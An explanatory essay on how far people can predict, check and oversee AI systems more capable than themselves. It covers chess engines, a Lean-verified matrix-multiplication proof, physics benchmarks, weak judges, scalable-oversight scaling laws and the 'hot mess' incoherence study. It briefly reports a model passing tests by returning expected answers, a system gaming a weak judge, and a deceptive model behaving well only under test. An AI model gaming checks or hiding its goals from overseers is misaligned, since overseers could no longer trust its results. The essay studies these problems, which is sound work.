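The argument shows only that a weaker player can't predict *every* move the engine makes. Even a beginner can predict its move when it is in check and has only one legal reply. The argument also doesn't rule out assigning probabilities to moves. Giving each of 20 legal moves a 5% probability is calibrated but not useful, and a grandmaster can make much better forecasts without being able to play like the engine.

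Step 2 also assumes that the prediction arrives in time to be used. A reader noted below the Arbital entry that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper to predict its exact moves. Working through three minutes of Deep Blue's search at one position per minute would take about 68,000 years. The entry includes the important condition "without machine aid". "Weaker" in step 4 has to mean weaker with a given amount of time and equipment, similar to the budget in Zhou and colleagues' definition of unpredictability.

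The most practical way around the argument is to run a copy. A spectator running the same engine on a laptop, at the same settings, will see its moves before they appear on the board, provided that randomness and rounding differences don't change the result. The argument still holds, because the spectator and the laptop together play as well as the engine. But a developer can use the same method to check a system before it acts, by running a copy on the same input, looking at what it proposes to do, and only then deciding whether to let the original proceed.

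Step 3 applies only to games complicated enough for a machine to play better than a person. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and then no machine can play it better.

Being hard to predict is not a sign of strength, since beginners' chess moves are hard to predict too. McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) trained a network called Maia specifically to predict amateurs' moves, and it predicted only about half of them correctly.

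A larger gap in skill makes the result more predictable only for an observer who knows the system's goal. The Elo formula assumes that both sides are trying to win, so the expected score of 0.99 does not apply if somebody has set the engine to lose on purpose or to keep a child interested, even though the engine is just as strong. The agent in CoinRun played well, but an observer who assumed that its goal was to reach the coin still forecast the wrong result.

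### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the argument more generally in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human. That person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. So nobody can consistently predict such a system's specific actions, even if they know its goals. Yampolskiy accepts that knowing the goals may still let people predict the outcome.

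This extends the chess argument to every subject. A chess player who can't predict an engine can turn to subjects in which people are still better than machines, but with a superintelligence there would be none left.

But it has the same gaps as the original. Predicting a system's decisions does not make someone as smart as the system if the prediction takes a thousand years. The theorem also rules out only the prediction of every decision, so it would still be true if people could foresee all but one of a million. It gives no estimate of how many decisions people will fail to foresee or how much those decisions will matter. Some behavior can also be guaranteed by design without contradicting the theorem. If a chess program can act only through an interface that rejects illegal moves, we know that it will never play one, however strong it becomes.

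### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A chess game can only be won, lost or drawn, so its result is easy to name in advance. But when a system answers an open question in mathematics, nobody knows the answer beforehand. An example from November 2026 concerns how fast computers can multiply matrices.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, because the result has n² entries and each takes n multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. The same method works on larger matrices if each is split into four blocks, which are then split in the same way, and so on. Doubling n then takes 7 times as many multiplications instead of 8 times as many. Since 7 is about 2^2.807, the total grows as about n^2.807. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, Xataka's *Hemos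 pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives the totals as 1,073,741,824 for the school method and 282,475,249 for Strassen's.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Doubling n multiplies the work by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 8 |
| 2.807 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 |
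| 2.371 | Best method known in 2024 | 5.2 |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 4.8 |
| 2 | Writing down the answer | 4 |

Each new method gave an upper bound on ω. Mathematicians' only lower bound was the one in the last row, which holds because the answer has n² entries and a computer must at least write them down.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a proof, written by an unnamed internal model, that ω is at least 9/4. The company's October result had shown that ω is at most 9/4, so its exact value is 9/4. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, states that any circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions and subtractions it uses. This bound is about 3 million for n = 1,024. For n = 2 it is 3, well below the 7 multiplications in Strassen's algorithm,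 so the bound is weak for small matrices.

In *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, Kasanmascheff describes a proof by contradiction that starts from a task seemingly unrelated to matrices.

1. The task is to check whether a list contains any item twice. A network can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours.
2. Suppose that some method multiplied matrices with an exponent below 9/4. It would supply formulas for compressing many such networks, each with its own list, into a single smaller one.
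3. Repeating the compression would make the network smaller than the least size that can do the job, which the paper works out separately.
4. No such network can exist, so neither can the method.

### Why the experts expected 2

The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recalls in his blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often told him with extreme confidence that ω was 2. He was sceptical but had no strong argument for a higher value.

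Half a century of better methods had lowered the known upper limit on the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.807 to 2.371. A falling series of upper limits doesn't show where it will stop, so every value from 2 to 2.371 fitted the evidence equally well. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that researchers' opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be". Intuition about particular cases didn't help either. Even the 3-by-3 case was still unsolved, and in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams remarks that it is hard for a human to look at a 100-by-100 matrix and think of the best possible algorithm.

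Nobody knew how to prove any limit above 2. Aaronson had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field. So he was more surprised that the model could prove such a limit at all than by the number 9/4.

The value of ω did not depend on chance, and anyone could have guessed 9/4, especially after October. But a forecaster would have had to solve the problem to have good grounds for the guess. Here Vinge's argument applies to the result as well as the action. Someone who trusted the model could have predicted that its answer would be correct, but not what the answer would be.

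### What Lean establishes

People can often check answers they could not have found. Splitting 8,051 into two factors takes some work, but a person with a pencil can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Someone who checks an answer before using it doesn't need to predict it. The checker must be reliable but doesn't have to be clever.

Lean is a programming language for checking proofs. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in Lean, and a fairly small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and the basic axioms, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof that ω is 9/4.

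The Lean version does not cover everything in the 111-page paper. The Russian report describes it as restricted to circuits that never divide. Kasanmascheff later reported that it also covers the exponent with division allowed, and that three proof checkers accepted the division-free version in an outside audit. OpenAI lists the limit for each particular size, n^(9/4)/2, as not yet formalised.

The certificate can settle a dispute without anyone reading the arguments. In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun published a construction that he says brings the exponent down to 2. If ω is 9/4, that construction must contain a mistake, even if nobody has looked for it.

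Without such a check, errors can reach publication, as they did in OpenAI's October release. The company had its model try about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. It later withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Xataka. thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three came from a group of papers that had no Lean proofs.

Mathematicians can rely on a theorem with a certified proof before they understand that proof. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs in it. One of them settled a conjecture that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for most of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI model, and called one of its central constructions "some alien craziness". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*,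 Yuen presumes that an AI-written proof in his own area is correct, partly because a Lean version reportedly exists, but says he will need time to digest it.

Lean also doesn't check whether the definitions mean what readers think they mean. Suppose somebody mistakenly defines "circuit" so strictly that nothing meets the definition. The statement "every circuit that multiplies matrices needs at least n^100 steps" is then true, because there are no circuits that could be counterexamples, and Lean will accept a proof. People still have to read the definitions and the theorem, but these are usually much shorter than the proof, and the reader doesn't need to be as good a mathematician as the proof's author.

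### Wrong answers in the answer key

Most scientific questions have no equivalent of Lean, so researchers usually check an answer against one that an expert worked out beforehand. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 such questions from theoretical physicists. Each had an unpublished answer that was easy to compare and hard to guess, and a typical question would take a world expert a day or less. One question requires finding a paper about black holes in five dimensions, adapting its equations to four, and solving them numerically. This took one of that paper's authors about a day.

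OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and software tools, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of $2.33. Chandra and colleagues had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found that Astra's answer was right in each of these cases and the experts' solutions had subtle errors.

This happens more often as systems improve, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that 6% of the answers in a key are wrong (an invented figure), that a system's errors are independent of the key's, and that the two never give the same wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a weaker model in the same test, got 54% right, so it would disagree with the key on about 49% of questions, and the key would be wrong in roughly one disagreement in eight. A system that gets 98% right would disagree on only about 8%, and the key would be wrong in about three disagreements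 out of four. In most of those disagreements, an examiner who trusted the key would mark a correct answer wrong.

The check still worked because the physicists could go over their calculations again once they knew where to look. Finding the slip with the model's answer in hand was easier than avoiding it. But they looked again because their answer differed from the model's. If both had relied on the same faulty formula from the literature, nobody would have had a reason to recheck.

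Astra failed only one problem, which required finding an equation that would produce a given curve. None of the five systems solved it. Chandra and colleagues ran the full test only once per system, so the scores could differ somewhat on another run.

### Tasks that nobody can mark

Chandra and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers so they could mark them, but they stress that such questions come late in research. A physicist first has to build a theory, decide what to ask of it and turn that into a calculation. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. When asked for new problems, agents tend to concentrate on details that a physicist would find dull. Chandra and colleagues offer this as an impression they can't quantify, which is part of the problem, since there is no answer key for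 whether a question is worth asking.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of problems that a program can mark. If the gap keeps growing, success on verifiable tasks will be a less and less reliable guide to how far people can trust the same system with open-ended ones.

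A check can also miss what people want even when it works as intended. In a mild example from the matrix paper, the proof uses a result about checking lists for repeats. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* states it as a minimum of about n(log n)^a logic gates for a list of n items, where a is a positive constant, so the number of gates needed per item grows with the list. For general circuits, researchers had tried since the early 1970s to prove that at least one problem of this kind needs more than a fixed number of gates per item.

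OpenAI had not announced this result. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found it while reading the paper, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). Zamir thinks it may matter more than the matrix result. He is sure it is correct, although the Lean version does not fully cover it. The model had done what it was asked, and nobody had asked it to report anything else of interest. Lean checks only the theorem it is given.

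The mismatch can also do harm. Automated tests are a good check on a program only if the easiest way to pass them is to write a program that works. One of the models in AuditBench passed its tests by returning the expected answers instead of writing a program that worked. A more capable system has more ways to pass a check without doing what the check was for.

### Judges weaker than the system they judge

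When no program can check a system's answers, a person or another model judges them, and that judge is often less capable than the system. The judge sometimes accepts wrong answers, and the system may find out which ones. Suppose a judge accepts 1% of bad answers. A system that submits one bad answer at random will almost always fail. If it can instead try 300 different bad answers and submit whichever looks most convincing, there is a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 95%, that the judge would accept at least one of the 300. Training against a judge can have the same effect, because it rewards whatever the judge accepts.

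One way researchers have tried to help the judge is debate, in which two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not see. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. But these judges lacked information rather than ability. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks and got mixed results where the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

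*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and measures it with the Elo formula used in chess. It estimates that an overseer facing a system 400 Elo points above it in general ability would win 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in a game of hidden roles, 10.0% in finding a backdoor in code, and 9.4% in a strategy game. In chess, a 400-point deficit gives an expected score of 9%. The overseer would do much better than that only in debate, so the structure of the task can matter as much as the size of the gap.

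A weak supervisor can also be more useful than its ability suggests. Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of them wrong. On language tasks, GPT-4 became far more accurate than its supervisor, apparently because the training brought out capabilities it already had instead of teaching it to copy the mistakes. The method worked less well for predicting which answers people prefer, a task closer to what developers need a judge for.

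### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

People can also narrow the capability gap by learning what the system has learned. Schut and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind that learned only by playing against itself. They looked for candidate concepts, which were directions in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from slightly worse ones. They kept the concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and were teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the network played better after training on examples of them.

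Then they gave four top grandmasters chess puzzles based on these concepts. The players tried one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to another, and then tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four scored higher on the last set than on the first. The researchers marked the answers by comparing them with AlphaZero's moves, so a higher score means the players had become better at predicting those moves.

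Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the gain may have come from practice. The concepts had also passed a test for being teachable, so the result shows little about concepts that failed it. There is broader evidence from Go, where Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals over 71 years and found that their decisions improved markedly after programs overtook them. The programs are still much stronger than the professionals.

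### While the gap lasts

Someone weaker than a system can often forecast whether it will succeed and check the answer afterwards, but can't reliably foresee how it will go about the task. In chess this hardly matters, because only the result counts and a sacrificed queen is no lasting loss. Outside chess, people care about the steps as well. An owner can know that an agent will almost certainly get a program to work without knowing which files it will delete on the way. The owner can forbid deletions or check for them, but those precautions don't cover steps the owner hasn't thought of.

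The uncertainty is epistemic, so a stronger predictor could remove it, whereas chaos limits any predictor with inexact measurements. In practice, that predictor is increasingly another AI system. When Moshkovitz couldn't follow the proof of her conjecture, she asked Astra what one part of it was meant to achieve, and Astra assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. The theorem's Lean certificate doesn't cover that explanation.

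## Mixed sources: sorting the errors of reasoning models

When an agent fails, the record of what it did often fits several explanations. The agent may have sampled an unlucky token, met a situation unlike those in its training, learned the wrong goal or lacked the skill. Repeating the task is an easy way to start telling these apart, because only some errors recur every time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

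### Errors that recur and errors that scatter

Hägele and colleagues gave a model each question at least 30 times and compared its answers with the correct one. The average squared error splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance measures how far the single answers scatter around their own average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one trained model and varied only the random draw and, on some tasks, the example questions in the prompt. Their measure is the share of the total error that comes from variance, added up over all questions q:

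error-incoherence = Σ variance(q) / Σ error(q)

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time. A score of 1 means its average answer is correct and every error is a departure from that average.

Take a question with four options, of which the first is correct. The correct answer is y = (1, 0, 0, 0), and a model that picks the second option gives f = (0, 1, 0, 0). Write f̂ for the average of the model's answers. Then

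E[ |y − f|² ] = |y − f̂|² + E[ |f̂ − f|² ]

A wrong pick has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an error of 2, all of it bias. A model that guesses at random, evenly among the four options, is wrong three times in four, so its average error is 1.5. Its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which gives a bias² of (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75, and the remaining 0.75 is variance.

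| Behaviour over many tries | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks evenly among the three wrong options | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Picks evenly among all four options | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| States a 25% chance for each option every time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise picks one particular wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

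Pure guessing scores only 0.5 on this version of the measure, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model is halfway to random. A model that has no information about the answer and assigns 25% to each option scores 0. The model in the last row makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, but it scores 0.9 because it is rarely wrong.

The main results use another version, based on the logarithms of the probabilities:

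E[ CE(y, f) ] = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[ KL(f̄ ‖ f) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The average f̄ is taken over the logarithms. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replaced zero with 10⁻¹². With that substitution, the even guesser scores about 0.93 instead of 0.5. They found the same trends with both versions, but scores from one can't be compared with scores from the other.

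### Longer reasoning, larger models, averaged answers

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. They answered questions about science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and AI safety, such as how they would respond to being switched off. They also attempted software problems from SWE-Bench-Verified, where the error is the share of automated tests that the agent's code fails. An agent that always passes the same two of four tests has an error of 0.5, all of it bias. If it instead passes each of the four tests in half of its runs, the error is still 0.5, but half is bias and half is variance.

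Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average number of tokens a model spent reasoning about each one, then divided them into equal groups. The clearest finding is that errors were less consistent in the groups with longer reasoning. On the software problems, errors were less consistent where the agent took more actions. For Qwen3, inconsistency rose with reasoning length almost identically at every model size, although the larger models got more answers right. The pattern on the safety questions may look more uniform than it is, because the charts for the multiple-choice version leave out sets of questions without a noticeable trend.

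Questions that take long reasoning tend to be harder, so difficulty could explain the rise in incoherence. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the 30 answers to each question at their median length. The longer half had much higher incoherence than the shorter half but about the same accuracy.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that isn't specific to the models. A long argument can make a plausible case for more of the options than a short one can, whoever is arguing. But if length alone scattered the answers, incoherence should have risen when the researchers behind the hot mess paper raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer. Instead, it fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This doesn't settle the point, because a larger budget also gives a model more room to correct itself. Long reasoning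 may be more a symptom than a cause of incoherence, since a model that loses track of the problem writes more and reaches a different answer each time.

The results on model size are mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Larger Gemma 3 models also made less consistent errors on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models did not.

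In a separate experiment, small networks with 47,000 to 5 million weights learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The larger ones reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right target before learning to reach it reliably. The networks ran at temperature zero, so the variance came from their 4,096 different starting points, not from random sampling.

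The third piece of evidence on size is a survey in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), the essay that inspired the project. Eleven people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations. Some people ranked them by intelligence and the others by coherence. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence.

When o4-mini answered every GPQA question 320 times and the answers were averaged in groups of up to 32, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the group size, as theory predicts. Bias stayed the same. For the even guesser, averaging three answers would cut the variance from 0.75 to 0.25 and the total error from 1.5 to 1. With 32 answers, almost no variance is left, but the average is still close to 25% for each option, so it doesn't indicate which one is correct. Agents often can't average several attempts,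 because they can't undo the first before making the second.

### A share says nothing about size

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent and resemble industrial accidents. Their summary of the work gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They recommend worrying relatively more about badly chosen training goals, which a model could still pursue consistently.

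In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the incoherence score is a ratio, so it doesn't reflect how large the bias and variance are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent but would hardly ever fail, so its score is no reason to expect it to be harmless. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because if such a model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would differ from run to run.

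The reply doesn't follow from the measure. The model in the last row of the table scores 0.9, and whenever it makes a mistake, it makes the same one. An agent that behaved well in nine runs out of ten and pursued a particular harmful goal in the tenth would get the same score. The variance share doesn't show whether failures resemble each other, so a researcher has to compare the failures directly.

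RobertM also argues that the paper assumes models don't hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a deceptive model would show up as bias, since it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. This holds only if the model acts on its goal while researchers are measuring it. If it behaves well in every test, there is no error to divide into bias and variance, whatever the model would do elsewhere. Hägele and colleagues accept that their method needs a well-defined target, such as a correct option or a set of automated tests, and that this limits what they can measure about hidden objectives.

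RobertM points out that consistency stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein says that more intelligent systems were clearly less consistent in two of three settings, but those two are the survey of opinions and the tiny networks. Among language models, the larger ones are sometimes more consistent and sometimes less, and Sohl-Dickstein himself calls the relationship complex.

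RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein disagree most about extrapolation. RobertM thinks the experiment with small networks provides almost no evidence about a superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends to predict such systems better than thought experiments do, because curves relating a model's average error to its size have often held from toy systems up to very capable ones. But those curves were regular enough to extend, and a trend that changes direction between easy and hard questions is much less useful for forecasting.

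Some of the dispute was about the word "incoherence". One of the authors commented on RobertM's post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he called sloppy in parts, but defended the paper.

Researchers can also separate scatter from consistent error without knowing the right answer, by testing whether a model's judgements fit together. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives wind a 50% chance, rain a 60% chance if there is wind, and rain a 20% chance if there isn't. It should then give rain a 40% chance overall. If it gives 30%, the gap is 10 points. The researchers repeat the questions in three wordings. A gap that stays near 10 points is a persistent inconsistency, while gaps that scatter around zero are noise from the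 wording. The test can't detect wrong beliefs that fit together perfectly.

### Different causes, same bias

Consistent errors can have different causes. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had learned the wrong goal. An image classifier may misclassify every photograph from an unfamiliar camera, and a model that can't do long division may give the same wrong answer to a problem every time. All three errors would count as bias, but the first calls for training on different game levels, the second for training on photographs from the new camera, and the third for a more capable model or a calculator.

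Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they did not measure the two separately.

Variance also has mixed sources. On GPQA, each set of 30 answers came from ten prompts with different example questions, each sampled three times. If answers differ only between prompts, the prompt is responsible, but if answers to the same prompt differ, the prompt can't be the only cause. An appendix to the paper counts how many questions had at least one changed answer under each kind of variation, but the main measure combines both kinds.

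Errors can move from variance to bias while the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose the even guesser runs at temperature zero on a deterministic server, so that it gives the same answer each time it is asked a given question. Over many questions it is still wrong three times in four, so its average error is still 1.5, but all of that error is now bias and the incoherence score has dropped from 0.5 to 0.

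Prompts can have a similar effect. *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures* describes how a looser prompt can let a model fall back on a generic response, which varies less from run to run but may be wrong in the same way each time. The split therefore describes a pattern of errors under particular settings, and finding the cause requires changing those settings.

### One bad order, six changes

A hypothetical agent orders stock for a hardware shop. One night the shop needs 400 boxes of screws, but the agent orders 4,000. The supplier has just started selling screws in packs of ten boxes, and the agent ordered 400 packs instead of 40. A smaller model that checks every order approved this one. The shop has a backup from just before the order, so an investigator can repeat the night and change one thing at a time.

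She starts by rerunning the agent 100 times with nothing changed, and it orders too much in 30 runs. The true failure rate is probably between 21% and 39%. If the agent had failed in all 100 runs, she could have ruled out the random draw as the explanation. If it had never failed, the cause would have been either very rare or something the backup didn't restore.

Next she freezes the environment by replacing the supplier's live website with a copy, so that prices, stock levels and delays are the same in every run. A recording of the pages from the original night wouldn't be enough, because the agent may open a page it didn't open then. The failure rate stays at about 30%, so changes on the website aren't causing the failures. If it had fallen to zero, she would have looked for the change on the site that caused the error.

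She tests for sensitivity to small differences by switching off the random draw, making the server deterministic and slightly changing the starting state. For example, she changes the number of hammers in stock from 212 to 213, which shouldn't affect the order for screws. She tries 50 such changes, and the agent orders the right amount each time. If the order had flipped between 40 and 400 packs, she could have learned little from a single repeatable run, because the next night's stock would have differed by more than one hammer.

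Then she turns the draw back on and swaps in the old catalogue, which lists single boxes. The agent now fails in only 2 of 100 runs, so the new format matters, but this doesn't show why. The agent may have overlooked the word "pack", been unable to convert packs into boxes, or learned to prefer large orders, which it had fewer chances to place with the old catalogue.

The investigator can test the agent's ability by asking how many packs make 400 boxes if a pack holds ten. The agent answers 40, so it can do the arithmetic. To choose between the other two explanations, she examines the agent's internal activity as it fills in the quantity. If she finds no trace of the pack size, the agent probably overlooked it. If the pack size is there and the agent orders 400 packs anyway, a learned preference for large orders becomes more likely. Reading the internal activity can only suggest a cause,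 because it changes nothing. She gets stronger evidence if adding the missing pack size to that activity corrects the order.

Finally, she shows the 30 bad orders to a more capable checker, which approves only 1. The shop's own checker had approved 20. The agent still writes a bad order in 30% of runs, but a bad order now reaches the supplier in 1% of runs instead of 20%. The capability gap between the agent and its checker explains why most of the bad orders got through, but not why the agent wrote them.

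### Why the shares don't add up

It is tempting to finish by giving each cause a percentage. The investigator has these failure rates for the random draw and the catalogue (the one missing combination also gave no failures when she tried it):

| | New catalogue | Old catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw on | 30% | 2% |
| Random draw off | 0% | 0% |

Switching off the draw removes all 30 percentage points, and going back to the old catalogue removes 28. These reductions add up to 58 points, more than the 30 there were to remove, because most of the failures need both an unfamiliar catalogue, which makes the wrong order fairly likely, and an unlucky draw, which selects it. Removing either one prevents those failures.

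Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it by comparing all four cells:

interaction = 30 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 28 points

The draw alone accounts for 2 points, the catalogue alone for none, and the combination for 28. An investigator who wants shares that add up to 30 can average over the order in which she makes the changes. If she fixes the draw first, it gets credit for 30 points and the catalogue for none. If she fixes the catalogue first, it gets 28 and the draw gets 2. The averages are 16 for the draw and 14 for the catalogue. These are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint result. They are a convention for sharing credit, and fixing only the draw would still prevent all 30 points.

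Two causes can also hide each other. If the agent both overlooked pack sizes and preferred large orders, correcting either fault alone might still leave an order that was far too big. Testing each correction separately would then suggest that neither fault mattered.

A change that reduces errors in one case can increase them in another. Switching off the random draw helped because the agent was more likely to get the order right than wrong. If a confusing catalogue made it 60% likely to get the order wrong, the same change could make it fail every time.

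Only testing every combination protects completely against these mistakes, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of factors. Six factors with two settings each have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and running each 100 times would take 6,400 runs. In practice, investigators test the pairs they have reason to suspect.

### Holding the judge fixed

Apple's researchers used the same approach on a real test of agents. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 258 tasks that involve reading images and using some of 511 software tools. One example is putting products from several photographs into a shopping cart. One language model plays the user, and another, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, judges whether the agent succeeded. An agent's score can therefore change because the agent acted differently or because the judge judged the same work differently.

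To separate the two, Ma and colleagues first repeated everything three times. Then they kept one set of recorded runs and repeated only the judging.

| Agent | Standard deviation, everything repeated | Standard deviation, only judging repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

If the two kinds of variation are independent, their variances add. For GPT-5.4, 1.21² − 0.95² leaves 0.56, or a standard deviation of about 0.75 points for the agent and the simulated user together. Judging would then account for more than half of the variance. For Kimi 2.6, the same subtraction gives an impossible negative variance, probably because three repetitions are too few. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.70 measured from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 4.4. Ma and colleagues conclude that both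 kinds of noise are small, but their data aren't enough to determine which is larger.

Three different judges also scored the same recorded runs, and the effect of changing the judge depended on which agent was being scored. A Qwen judge gave agents from its own family scores that were 6.8 points higher on average than a Gemini judge gave them, but for all other agents the difference was only 1.3 points. The effect of how agents called their tools also depended on the agent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 7.7 points higher when it wrote code than when it used structured commands, GPT-5.4 scored only 1.2 points higher, and Kimi 2.6 did better with structured commands.

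Changing only one thing can be hard even in software. Gemini had written the tasks, and to check whether it had made them easier for Gemini models, Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new ones from the same 258 outlines. GPT-5.4 failed to produce usable data for 80 outlines, and an automatic quality check rejected another 78, which left 100 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored lower on its own tasks (31%) than on Gemini's (39%), so it evidently gained no advantage from writing them. But two Claude models also scored lower on the new tasks, by 9 points each. These tasks had not gone through the human review or the check that they were solvable, so the scores may have dropped because some tasks were faulty, not because the writer changed.

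Ma and colleagues also sorted failures by cause. Of the 132 failures by Claude 4.5 Opus, the best agent in the test, they attribute 53% to wrong information taken from the images, 23.5% to not completing the main task, 14.4% to missed instructions and 9.1% to unwanted side effects. Each failure gets exactly one label, based on which of the judge's criteria it failed. The labels describe what went wrong but don't show what would have prevented it, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the causes with a controlled change. They suggest comparing tasks with and without images. If Opus succeeded when given the facts from each image as text, that would show that misreading the images was a cause of its failures.
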